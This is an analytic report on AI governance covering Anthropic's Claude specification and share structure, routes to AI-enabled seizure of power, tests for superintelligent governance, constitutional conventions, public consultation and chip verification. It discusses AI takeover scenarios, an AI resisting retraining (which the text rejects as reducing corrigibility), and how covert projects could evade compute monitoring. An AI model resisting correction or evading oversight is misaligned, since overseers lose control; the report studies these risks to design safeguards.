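Anthropic calls its specification for its AI model Claude a constitution. Hall considers it thoughtful and acknowledges that it anticipates abuse by Anthropic itself. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, and to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic. But Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow". It could also retrain Claude to believe that whatever the company does is ethical.

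Hall compares Anthropic with Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and a free press and wanted to abolish torture. Nothing bound Frederick's successors to those values. A new chief executive or a hostile buyer could likewise take control of Claude without sharing the values of the people who wrote its rules. Hall makes the same criticism of OpenAI's Model Spec and Google's AI Principles, but thinks OpenAI was wise to avoid the word "constitution".

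The best reply to Hall is that a specification restrains anyone who cannot rewrite it and slows down the rest. A customer, a government agency or a rogue employee who asks for help with a coup would face a model trained to refuse. Even the company's leaders would need time, computing power and skilled staff to retrain it, and some of those staff might object or warn the public. This reply fails if a few people can retrain a model in secret, or if they already have a copy that nobody trained to refuse.

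Training the AI to resist being rewritten would make the specification more secure against its authors, but it would also make the AI less corrigible. The AI would defend its developer's mistakes as firmly as its good rules, and people could no longer repair a flaw in its goals. Restricting the people who can order retraining is safer. An institutional constitution could, for example, require an outside body to approve any change to the rules on seizing power, and let auditors check every model the company uses internally or sells.

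### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's corporate structure binds people in a way that its specification for Claude cannot. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, divides power among five classes of stock. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the company began trading on 19 November.

| Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
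|---|---|---|
| **Long-Term Benefit Trust** (one Class T share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| **The seven co-founders' company** (one Class F share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| **Public and other ordinary shareholders** (Class A) | The remaining 49.9% | Yes |
| **Employees other than the co-founders** (Class E) | A few specified matters | No |
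| **Mainly business partners**, including Amazon and Google (Class N) | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust's power over Claude is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that executives and staff decide how to train and release the model, under the board's supervision. According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a dangerous project, they would have to advise against it or choose directors who would stop it.

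The founders' power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) imply that together they own about a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. A majority of the founders decides how to use the special share. If there is no majority, its votes are split the same way as those of the Class A shareholders. Four of the seven founders can therefore control the share now, and two could control it if only three remained.

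The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders can elect the other three. The trust has less control over one of its four seats, the "designated" seat, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of employees. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

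That one seat could decide who controls the board. If the designated director sided with the founders' three directors, the four would have a majority. The trust could try to dismiss the designated director, but the employees could prevent it. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and this is one way they might do it.

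The trust can also weaken itself by failing to fill its board seats. In October one was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the chief executive would have broken a tie under the charter in force early that month.

It is harder to establish who can remove the trustees or abolish the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out. Yet in June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that said a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In an early October post, loops found no such power in the charter, which required the trust's consent before anyone could turn its share into ordinary stock. loops presumed that the power was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A few weeks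 before the sale of shares, outsiders therefore couldn't tell who could abolish the body that elects most of the board.

Charter amendments ordinarily need board approval and then a stockholder vote. The founders' 50.1% lets them defeat any amendment that goes to a general vote, but they cannot start an amendment without a board majority, so the designated seat matters here too.

The two special shares have different rules on expiry. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders at their company has stayed below three for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its possible disappearance, after which directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

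As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety before profit, but it doesn't require them to put safety first. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety, and its four members in October came from global health, central banking, national security and physics.

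OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too much on legal powers. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Stokel-Walker cites the episode in asking who at Anthropic could actually refuse when commercial and safety interests conflict. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in one such dispute, but in a crisis they, like OpenAI's staff, could have more influence than the charter gives them.

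The structure partly meets Hall's demands, since it divides power and could outlast the founders. But the trustees choose their own successors, the founders can't lose their special vote while enough of them stay, and no outside body has the right to halt a training run.

### Using AI to seize power

Hall wants a constitution to prevent AI dictatorship, a danger that has worried AI developers for years. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, warned Elon Musk against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Hall distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship. A company might become too powerful for any government to regulate, a government might use AI to watch and predict its citizens so well that opposition became impossible, or an AI might pursue its own goals without people being able to stop it. In the first two, the AI could be perfectly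 aligned with the people who control it.

A small group trying to seize a country has usually needed soldiers, officials and technicians, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did this work, the group would not need these people's consent. AI would also remove some of the incentives that keep a constitution in force. The English Crown complied with Parliament because it needed taxes, and OpenAI's employees could force Altman's return because the company needed them. A government or company whose AI supplied its labour, research and security would need much less from other people.

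Hall therefore wants the limits in place before developers build such systems. Once a company could outthink regulators, outmanoeuvre competitors and shape public opinion, it might be too late to impose any. As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic create an external board of five to seven members whose only task is to prevent an AI dictatorship. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests, decisions about deployment and internal deliberations. The board, or enough employees by petition, could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review. At a minimum, the board could warn the public.

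This would be easy to try, but the power to delay a release may cover the wrong decision, because a group planning to seize power would not need to release its model to customers. It could use thousands of copies inside the company to find weaknesses in military networks or plan a propaganda campaign. The board's authority would have to extend to large-scale internal use, and auditors would need access to usage records to detect such use. The 90 days would also be wasted unless someone had the power to prohibit the use afterward.

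Hall allows for enforcers other than governments. An independent trust, or an insurer with the right to inspect the company, could enforce the limits under contract, as long as the company could not dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone. To avoid falling behind, a company could promise to accept outside review that could halt its work once its main rivals did the same. Hall also suggests that credible limits might attract investors and researchers, as such limits arguably attracted capital to England after 1688.

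A contract would offer little protection against a state. If a president ordered a company to hand over its model and disable its refusals, the external board could protest, but only courts, legislators or disobedient officials could stop the president. A law would have to forbid the use of AI against constitutional government, and the armed forces would need to keep enough people in their chain of command for human refusal to matter. Plan A's open research would also help by letting outsiders look for secret loyalties in a model's training, and Forethought's divided keys would prevent any one government from unlocking a stored copy.

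### When the governor is far more capable than the governed

These safeguards assume that judges, auditors and voters can understand what they are checking. Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, asks what would happen if they couldn't. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with one limited role in government, such as checking treaty compliance. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the role, and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI is aligned well enough to attempt the task people gave it. The handover at the end of Plan A, which would give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, would be a broadly similar arrangement.

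Rost applies six tests, and an arrangement must pass all of them:

| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimacy** | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| **Accountability** | Can overseers see what it does, demand reasons and impose sanctions? | Depends on technical progress |
| **Corrigibility** | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
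| **Non-domination** | Can people contest its decisions well enough that it has no unchecked power over them? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| **Subsidiarity** | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| **Resilience** | Can the rest of the system survive its failure? | Fails, but better design might help |

The test of legitimacy fails because citizens could not follow the AI's reasoning. Rost separates two causes: people may lack the tools to inspect the system, which engineers may be able to fix, or the reasoning may be beyond human minds even when fully visible, which engineers cannot fix. Citizens might instead judge the AI by its results, as they judge a central bank, but the AI would understand the measures of success better than they did and could influence those measures. It would also be hard to work out what would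 have happened without the AI.

Non-domination, an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, even if they never use it. Rost argues that the AI's vastly greater ability gives it this kind of power however well people design the institution around it, because a formal right to overrule the AI gives people little protection if they can't exercise it.

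Subsidiarity fails because the AI's role would keep growing. Legislatures impressed by its work might delegate more to it, so drafters could make the mandate hard to extend. A crisis might push the AI beyond its mandate, so they could write emergency procedures in advance. The boundaries between policy areas are vague, so they could let an independent body settle disputes about them. Resilience is a problem because everything depends on one system. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, which might also reduce the danger of domination.

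A superintelligence could fail the tests together, because seeing what it does, judging its explanations and knowing when to punish it would all depend on the same human ability to evaluate it. A central bank that fails one test need not fail the others. Even if it explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governors and replace them. If people lack the ability to evaluate a superintelligence, adding another committee of the same kind achieves little.

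This is Rost's most useful result, but the verdict on legitimacy assumes that people could not assess a superintelligence's reasons. They might be able to, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician can often follow a proof that they could never have discovered. Rost replies that an AI confined to reasoning humans can understand would lose its advantage. That seems too strong, though few political decisions come with anything like a proof. Rost does accept that the failure becomes a technical problem if people merely lack the tools to inspect the reasoning.

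The classification of the failures is also questionable. Rost treats corrigibility as something technical progress might secure, but non-domination as something better design cannot. Yet if people could reliably switch the AI off, its power would no longer be wholly unchecked. Rost could answer that a switch protects people only if they can tell when to use it, but then the two problems are more closely connected than they appear in the table.

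Rost considers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a ruler defined as smarter than everyone, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do well on accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligent ruler could pass them. The tests are also stricter than the standard people apply to governments, since Rost acknowledges that existing institutions don't fully satisfy all six.

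Much of the argument would also apply to a human council that commands a superintelligence. The council could foresee a court's objections, prepare explanations that no auditor could fault, and win elections against opponents with weaker tools. A constitution could reduce this advantage by giving courts, auditors and the political opposition AI systems as capable as the council's own, run by staff the council can't dismiss.

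## Choosing who writes the rules and how the public takes part

People may reject a constitution because of who wrote it, so it matters who writes the limits on whoever directs the AI. In 1778 the Massachusetts legislature sent the state's towns a draft constitution, and they turned it down, mainly because the legislature had written it. Many Americans then feared that officials who wrote their own rules would claim too much power. A special convention wrote the next draft, which the state ratified in 1780 and still uses. The historian Lepore tells this story in *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives* to argue that Americans should revive conventions to deal with AI. An AI company that writes its own constitution invites the same suspicion as the legislature did, and so does a government that writes the rules for an AGI project it hopes to run.

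A body has *legitimacy* when people accept its right to decide, even if they dislike the decision. The main ways to convene rule-makers for AI draw on different sources of it:

| Way to convene | Who takes part | Who ratifies | Time needed | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Negotiation between governments** | Officials chosen by each government | Each state, under its own law | Usually years | Consent of the states that sign |
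| **Constituent assembly** | Delegates from a founding group of states and later joiners | A set share of the participating states | Months to draft, plus time to recruit members and ratify | Consent of the members, and of voters if they elect the delegates |
| **Convention at an AI milestone** | The United States and countries that also pause | Each state, under its own law | One month, then ratification | Consent of the states that sign, backed by American power |
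| **Mass public deliberation** | Users of AI systems, then citizens' assemblies | A global citizens' assembly, if there is time | Months for a first draft, years for the rest | The number and variety of people who take part |

### Negotiation between governments

MIRI's treaty, Forethought's joint project and Plan A would all begin with talks between governments. Courts and diplomats already recognise agreements made this way, so no new kind of authority is needed. But the public takes part only through its government, and many governments don't hold free elections. The talks can also take years, as they did for the START treaty. States can start sooner with a framework convention, which sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes one for AI.

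The widest official gathering so far was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026), 163 countries sent delegations, including some of the poorer states that smaller talks leave out. More than 1,000 other organisations took part. The meeting mainly produced a non-binding summary by its co-chairs.

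Admitting companies and campaign groups to a forum does not necessarily bring in the public. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) reports on a workshop of more than 50 people held before the Dialogue. A primary concern there was that such forums favour those with money and specialised knowledge. Davies (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, proposes "docking points" at which officials would hear and consider the results of citizens' assemblies from around the world, though the public would have no vote.

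### A constituent assembly modelled on 1787

Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, want smaller states to start planning an assembly on AI and digital communications without the superpowers. Their model is the 1786 Annapolis meeting, where delegates from five American states called for the 1787 Philadelphia convention that wrote the US Constitution. As few as seven varied countries would draw up the assembly's rules and then recruit dozens more. The assembly's charter would become binding once 65% of participating states had ratified it. China and the United States could join at any time, on equal terms or with moderately more voting power. The assembly would also set up a public-private consortium to build the most capable safe AI.

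Guerreschi hoped that a summit in Geneva in June 2024 would lead to a constitutional convention for AI, as the Annapolis Convention of 1786 had led to the U.S. Constitutional Convention. *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* reported that the organisers were "close to" gathering the first five to seven states. Lepore wrote in 2025 that there had still been no constitutional convention for AI.

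The analogy leaves out much of why the 1787 convention succeeded. The thirteen states had fought a war together and already shared a Congress. Specially elected conventions ratified the Constitution, not state legislatures as Guerreschi and Savio say, and this let its supporters claim the authority of the people over that of the state governments. The Philadelphia delegates also exceeded their instructions, which were to revise the Articles of Confederation. Amending the Articles required the consent of all thirteen states, but the delegates replaced them and declared that ratification by nine states was enough. A government that knows this history might hesitate to send delegates to an assembly with an open mandate.

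The biggest omission is how to deal with countries that stay out. The US Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when the Senate voted to cut off its trade. A coalition of small countries could not put that kind of pressure on China or the United States. If only the original seven took part, five ratifications would exceed the 65% threshold, and the charter might then not bind any country with a frontier developer.

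Guerreschi and Savio reply that even without the superpowers, the members would bargain better together over trade and safety rules. This is plausible and may be the best reason to try. Their consortium is less plausible, because even the richer governments in Forethought's project may struggle to pay for the largest training runs.

### A month's pause at a threshold set in advance

In *Idea*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) proposes holding the convention when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed a set threshold. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had crossed it, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators.

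During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. These delegates would have a say, but MacAskill expects the United States would probably still make the final decisions, since a plan that gave others more power would be much harder to get adopted. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he describes as largely an American text.

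MacAskill wants the threshold to come late enough that leaders can see an intelligence explosion approaching within the period they normally plan for. By then AI systems could also help the delegates deliberate. But the threshold must come before there is a serious risk of AI takeover, and before one country is so far ahead that the others can no longer gain leverage by threatening to withhold essential equipment, steal the technology or, in the extreme, use nuclear weapons.

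A fixed threshold would also turn a gradual change into an event that politicians and campaigners can prepare for, but the experts might get the moment wrong. One reader of the proposal worried that benchmarks might trigger the pause when progress was not exploding, or that governments might wait for an explosion that never came while dangers from gradual progress built up.

A month is very short for the proposed agenda. MacAskill lists ten illustrative subjects, so delegates would have three days for each if they took them in turn. The subjects include limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and issues nobody has thought of yet.

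Past conventions had less to do and took longer. Guerreschi and Savio say the Philadelphia convention lasted two months, but it sat for nearly four, and the ninth state didn't ratify the Constitution until nine months later. The San Francisco conference of 1945 finished the UN Charter in two months, but the great powers had prepared a draft the year before. Even one country's legislature can take longer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate fraud, took about eight months to pass after Enron collapsed.

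MacAskill expects that planning the convention would encourage governments to do much of the drafting beforehand, and that AI would speed up the rest. AI could help compare texts and find compromises, but it can't make a parliament ratify a treaty. A month might therefore be enough to sign agreements that were nearly ready, or to agree on a longer pause, but not to write a set of treaties from scratch.

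The convention could extend the pause, but this weakens the argument that the plan is feasible. MacAskill thinks the United States could stop for a month and stay ahead, because its lead is probably well over a month. Each extension would use up more of that lead. The deadline also helps any delegation that wants no limits, since it only has to stall for 30 days. If the pause instead lasted until the members ratified a minimum set of rules, delegations that wanted limits could wait, but the United States would be much less likely to promise such a pause.

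### A global consultation through AI systems

The political theorist Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, would ask the public directly. The essay, which the magazine Noema published in August 2026, says the best method would be several years of meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Because there may not be time, Landemore proposes three stages:

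1. AI systems ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. The systems turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, with the results broken down by region so that disagreements remain visible.
2. Participants debate the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Citizens' assemblies in every country, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

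Only a few companies can reach that many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta's AI also has about a billion. Courts could not enforce the finished constitution, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, as they do the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Those who refused to take part might lose access to joint research or chip supplies.

Landemore admits that a text drawn from a "massive but possibly unrepresentative fraction of humanity" would have limited legitimacy. A billion people is about an eighth of the world's population. Guerreschi and Savio say that one in eight adults could vote in the United States when it adopted its Constitution. They also estimate that more than three billion people have no internet connection or can't read.

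Landemore's defence is that the early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this instead of discarding the constitutions. But the United States did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. Landemore wants to begin with the quick stage because decisions about AI may be too urgent to delay, so there might not be time for such a slow correction.

The AI systems that summarise the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they abandoned, but concedes that a few companies would still control all the models.

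The companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be running a consultation about their own powers. In September, Landemore (2026) called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. That would remove the conflict of interest but leave open who would make a company or a state obey the assembly.

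### What completed exercises have changed

Public consultation on AI is already common. A new case book describes more than 80 exercises from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants, according to University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The four in the table show the range of methods. The sources are Landemore for the Anthropic exercise; *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* by moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, for the Taiwanese one; *Collective alignment* (2025) by OpenAI for the OpenAI one; and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) by EPFL AI Center for the Swiss one.

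| Exercise | Participants | Method | Result | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023** | About 1,000 Americans | They supplied principles, and Anthropic trained a model on them | Less biased answers in some areas | Anthropic did not open its January 2026 constitution for Claude to the public |
| **Taiwan, March 2024** | 447 people | An afternoon of online debate in 44 small groups | Calls for stricter standards, fines and independent evaluation | Possible influence on an anti-fraud law |
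| **OpenAI, 2025** | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Each ranked four answers to each of 5–20 prompts | About 80% agreement with OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others |
| **French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025** | 40 people | Four days of expert hearings and debate | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office | Advisory only |

Taiwan has the best claim to have changed a law through public participation. Audrey Tang, its digital minister at the time, says that more than 85% of participants were happy with the final package and the rest could live with it. Tang also says that the package then became law and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94%.

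The record supports a weaker claim, that the assembly may have influenced one of the two laws Tang names. The digital signatures law, passed in May 2024, was already under way. Two weeks before the assembly met, Taipei Times (2024) reported that Tang was urging the legislature to pass it. The anti-fraud bill came later and passed in July, but moda says only that the assembly's results "correspond" to the draft. A fall in scams would be evidence that the law worked, but it wouldn't show whether citizens had shaped it.

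Random invitations don't guarantee a representative group, because most people decline. The Taiwanese ministry sent 200,000 text messages and received 1,760 valid replies, less than 1%. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for all four days. Of the volunteers, 49% had a higher education, compared with 44% of all respondents, and fewer were on the political right. The organisers weighted the final draw by education, which reduced the share with a higher education to 37.5%. They could not correct for any other traits that made people willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

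OpenAI's figure of 80% is only indirect evidence that participants agreed with the Model Spec, because they never read it. They ranked answers, one of OpenAI's models ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI compared the two rankings. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants, and its own staff decided which to adopt. It lists legitimacy among the project's limitations, because people may find such an automated process hard to interpret.

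Some consultations do not try to recruit a representative sample. California opened its Engaged California programme on AI to every resident in May 2026. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the strongest support was for holding companies accountable for harm, limiting the effects of AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the results will "help guide" policy. In Edinburgh, 99 officials, professionals and members of the public met for a day in spring 2026. According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, they used their report to ask for a permanent British citizens' assembly on AI, which would at least be harder to ignore than a single event.

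These exercises show that ordinary people can produce sensible proposals about AI, but they are weak evidence that the public would accept a global authority. In the Swiss survey, 31% of respondents said their own government should have primary responsibility for governing AI, while 7% chose international organisations, 6% chose technology companies and 27% didn't know. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which is a problem for any plan that relies on those companies to consult the public.

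### Altman's plan for an elected board

In 2016 Sam Altman read James Madison's notes on the Philadelphia convention while thinking about how to bring AI into the world democratically. According to Lepore, he told The New Yorker that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. He said OpenAI intended to set up a board to govern the technology, with members elected by people across much of the world, but it never did.

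Later versions gave the public a smaller role. By 2023, according to *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King* in The New Atlantis, Altman imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a governing document for AI developers to follow. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input, according to the news site The Decoder. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, so a company would have to keep asking for input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

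In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Marcus (2024) compared the 2016 promise with OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a safety committee made up of the company's own directors, including Altman. The survey on the Model Spec followed in 2025. In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) again presented a choice between power held by a few companies and power held by people, and called for democratic processes so that AI labs do not make the decisions alone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* finds it unclear how this would work while AI companies spend millions on lobbying.

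In ten years, the public's proposed role shrank from electing the decision-makers to answering questions, and OpenAI's staff may or may not act on the answers. OpenAI never had to cancel the elected board, because Altman had only described the plan to a magazine and nobody outside the company could enforce it. A company could make such a promise harder to drop by writing it into its charter with a date and a penalty. For example, if voters had not elected the board by that date, the company would need a regulator's approval to change its model specification.

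The American promise to pause for a month could lapse in the same way, since a president may not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. Congress could write the pause into law. MacAskill also suggests that AI researchers form a union whose members would stop work if the United States broke its word. They would have to act quickly, because a strike would lose its leverage once AI systems could do their work.

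## Checking that states and companies comply

A government that promises to pause AI development, or to keep training runs below a limit, needs a way to show its rivals that it is keeping its word. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, most proposals begin with the hardware. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, calls compute one of the most promising things to check. Frontier AI requires it, and officials can control the movement and design of chips.

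In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the approaches of the European Union, Britain and the United States (including President Biden's revoked executive order) all relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect unreported training runs.

### What an inspector has to establish

An inspector checking whether a state is keeping to a limit on AI development has to find out how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are running. If the agreement also requires safety tests, the inspector has to confirm that the developer tested the same model it uses.

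The table below shows how to check each claim. The hardware ratings follow Ansari, who sorted 20 mechanisms into four grades: deployable now, near-term (engineering work but no new science), in need of research and development (R&D), and speculative. The last row follows *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

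| Claim to check | Means | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How many chips exist** | Factory and sales records, customs data, a chip registry | Analysis of trade data now, a registry in the near term | Incomplete records of chips already sold |
| **Where they are** | Inspections, power records, chips that report their location | Inspections now, software location checks in the near term | Inspections take much labour and aren't continuous |
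| **What they are running** | Cloud providers' records, monitoring devices, meters inside chips | Providers' records now, secure devices and meters after R&D | Nobody has shown that the devices withstand a determined state |
| **Whether a model passed its tests** | Confidential tests on secure hardware | After R&D | The tests themselves may be poor |
| **Whether anyone is hiding something** | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | With relatively little preparation | Success depends on people's loyalty and on luck |

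Baker and colleagues group the ways of checking compliance into six layers: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could be enough by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weak points.

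Extra layers of verification help more when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures are unrelated, there is a 12.5% chance (0.5³) that all three miss it, so together they catch it 87.5% of the time. But whistleblower programmes and interviews can both fail because staff are loyal to the project, so having both adds less than this calculation suggests.

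### Counting chips and finding them

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer. Inspectors at those plants could assign each AI chip a unique ID and record where it went, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

Governments would have to trace older chips through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate by AI Futures Project that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way. Kokotajlo says in the interview by Rodriguez and Cox that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

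Recent smuggling shows both the value of such records and their limits. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips that had probably reached users in China despite nearly four years of export controls. It also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. It is encouraging that outsiders with no power of inspection could find this much. But because of smuggling, a registry that started from today's sales records would have gaps from the start.

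Physical inspection needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can increasingly work together as one large one, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

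Chips could also help verify their own location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a 10-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check is only as secure as the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, so Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would first need better protection against tampering.

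### How complete the count must be

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 hidden chips are enough for a dangerous project. The share of chips that inspectors have to account for then depends on how many there are in the world:

| World stock of chips (illustrative) | Largest share that may be missing | Share to account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 99% |
| 200 million | 0.05% | 99.95% |
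| 1 billion | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Much of the hundredfold improvement between the first row and the last could come without inspectors getting better at finding missing chips. If 100,000 of the first 10 million chips are missing and inspectors record every later chip at the factory, the missing share falls to 0.01% by the time the stock reaches 1 billion. Inspectors would instead have to ensure that almost none of the 990 million new chips go missing from the factories.

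Better algorithms also make compliance harder to check, because the same work takes fewer chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate MIRI's draft cites, then after four years about 1,200 chips could do what once took 100,000. With a world stock of 1 billion chips, inspectors would then have to account for all but about one in 800,000.

Hidden chips would also matter more under a halt than under Plan A, because the licensed data centres under Plan A would have far more compute. A halt that also stopped chip production would give inspectors fewer chips to count, but they would have to count them more accurately.

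### What a covert Chinese project might achieve

AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute China could hide from Plan A. According to a passage from its analysis quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a well-run Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team is 80% confident that the true figure is in this range. Its median estimate, before allowing for the chance of detection, is hardware equal to 1.5 million H100 chips. That would be about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist in the story's world at the start of 2029.

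Even the bottom of that range would be about 200,000 chips, twice the number in the illustration above. Plan A therefore depends mainly on a hidden project being too slow to matter, rather than on finding every chip. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, a member of the AI 2040 team estimates a chance of around 10% that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Alexander says a country using the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

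These estimates assume that the United States enforces the deal competently and that a hidden project has about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. They also assume that the project can't easily use the legal expert-level models for its research, because monitors in the data centres would notice, and that algorithms advance slowly, which limits how much a hidden project can copy. The figures come from a model built on these judgements, and *Additional research for Plan A* says members of the team had different intuitions and are still very uncertain.

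A critic in the same discussion thinks 1.5 million hidden chips may be plenty. The critic estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second, and that the chips could perform 1.5 million to 6 million petaFLOP per second. If the project found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, it could run the equivalent of more than a million minds.

In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, a reply to a similar worry argues that sudden breakthroughs that need little compute have been rare, and that people have long tried and failed to design brain-like AI. This is reasonable evidence about the next few years but weaker evidence about the late 2030s, when some of what Plan A's expert-level AI systems learned from alignment research might also help someone build a more efficient mind.

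### Finding out what the chips are running

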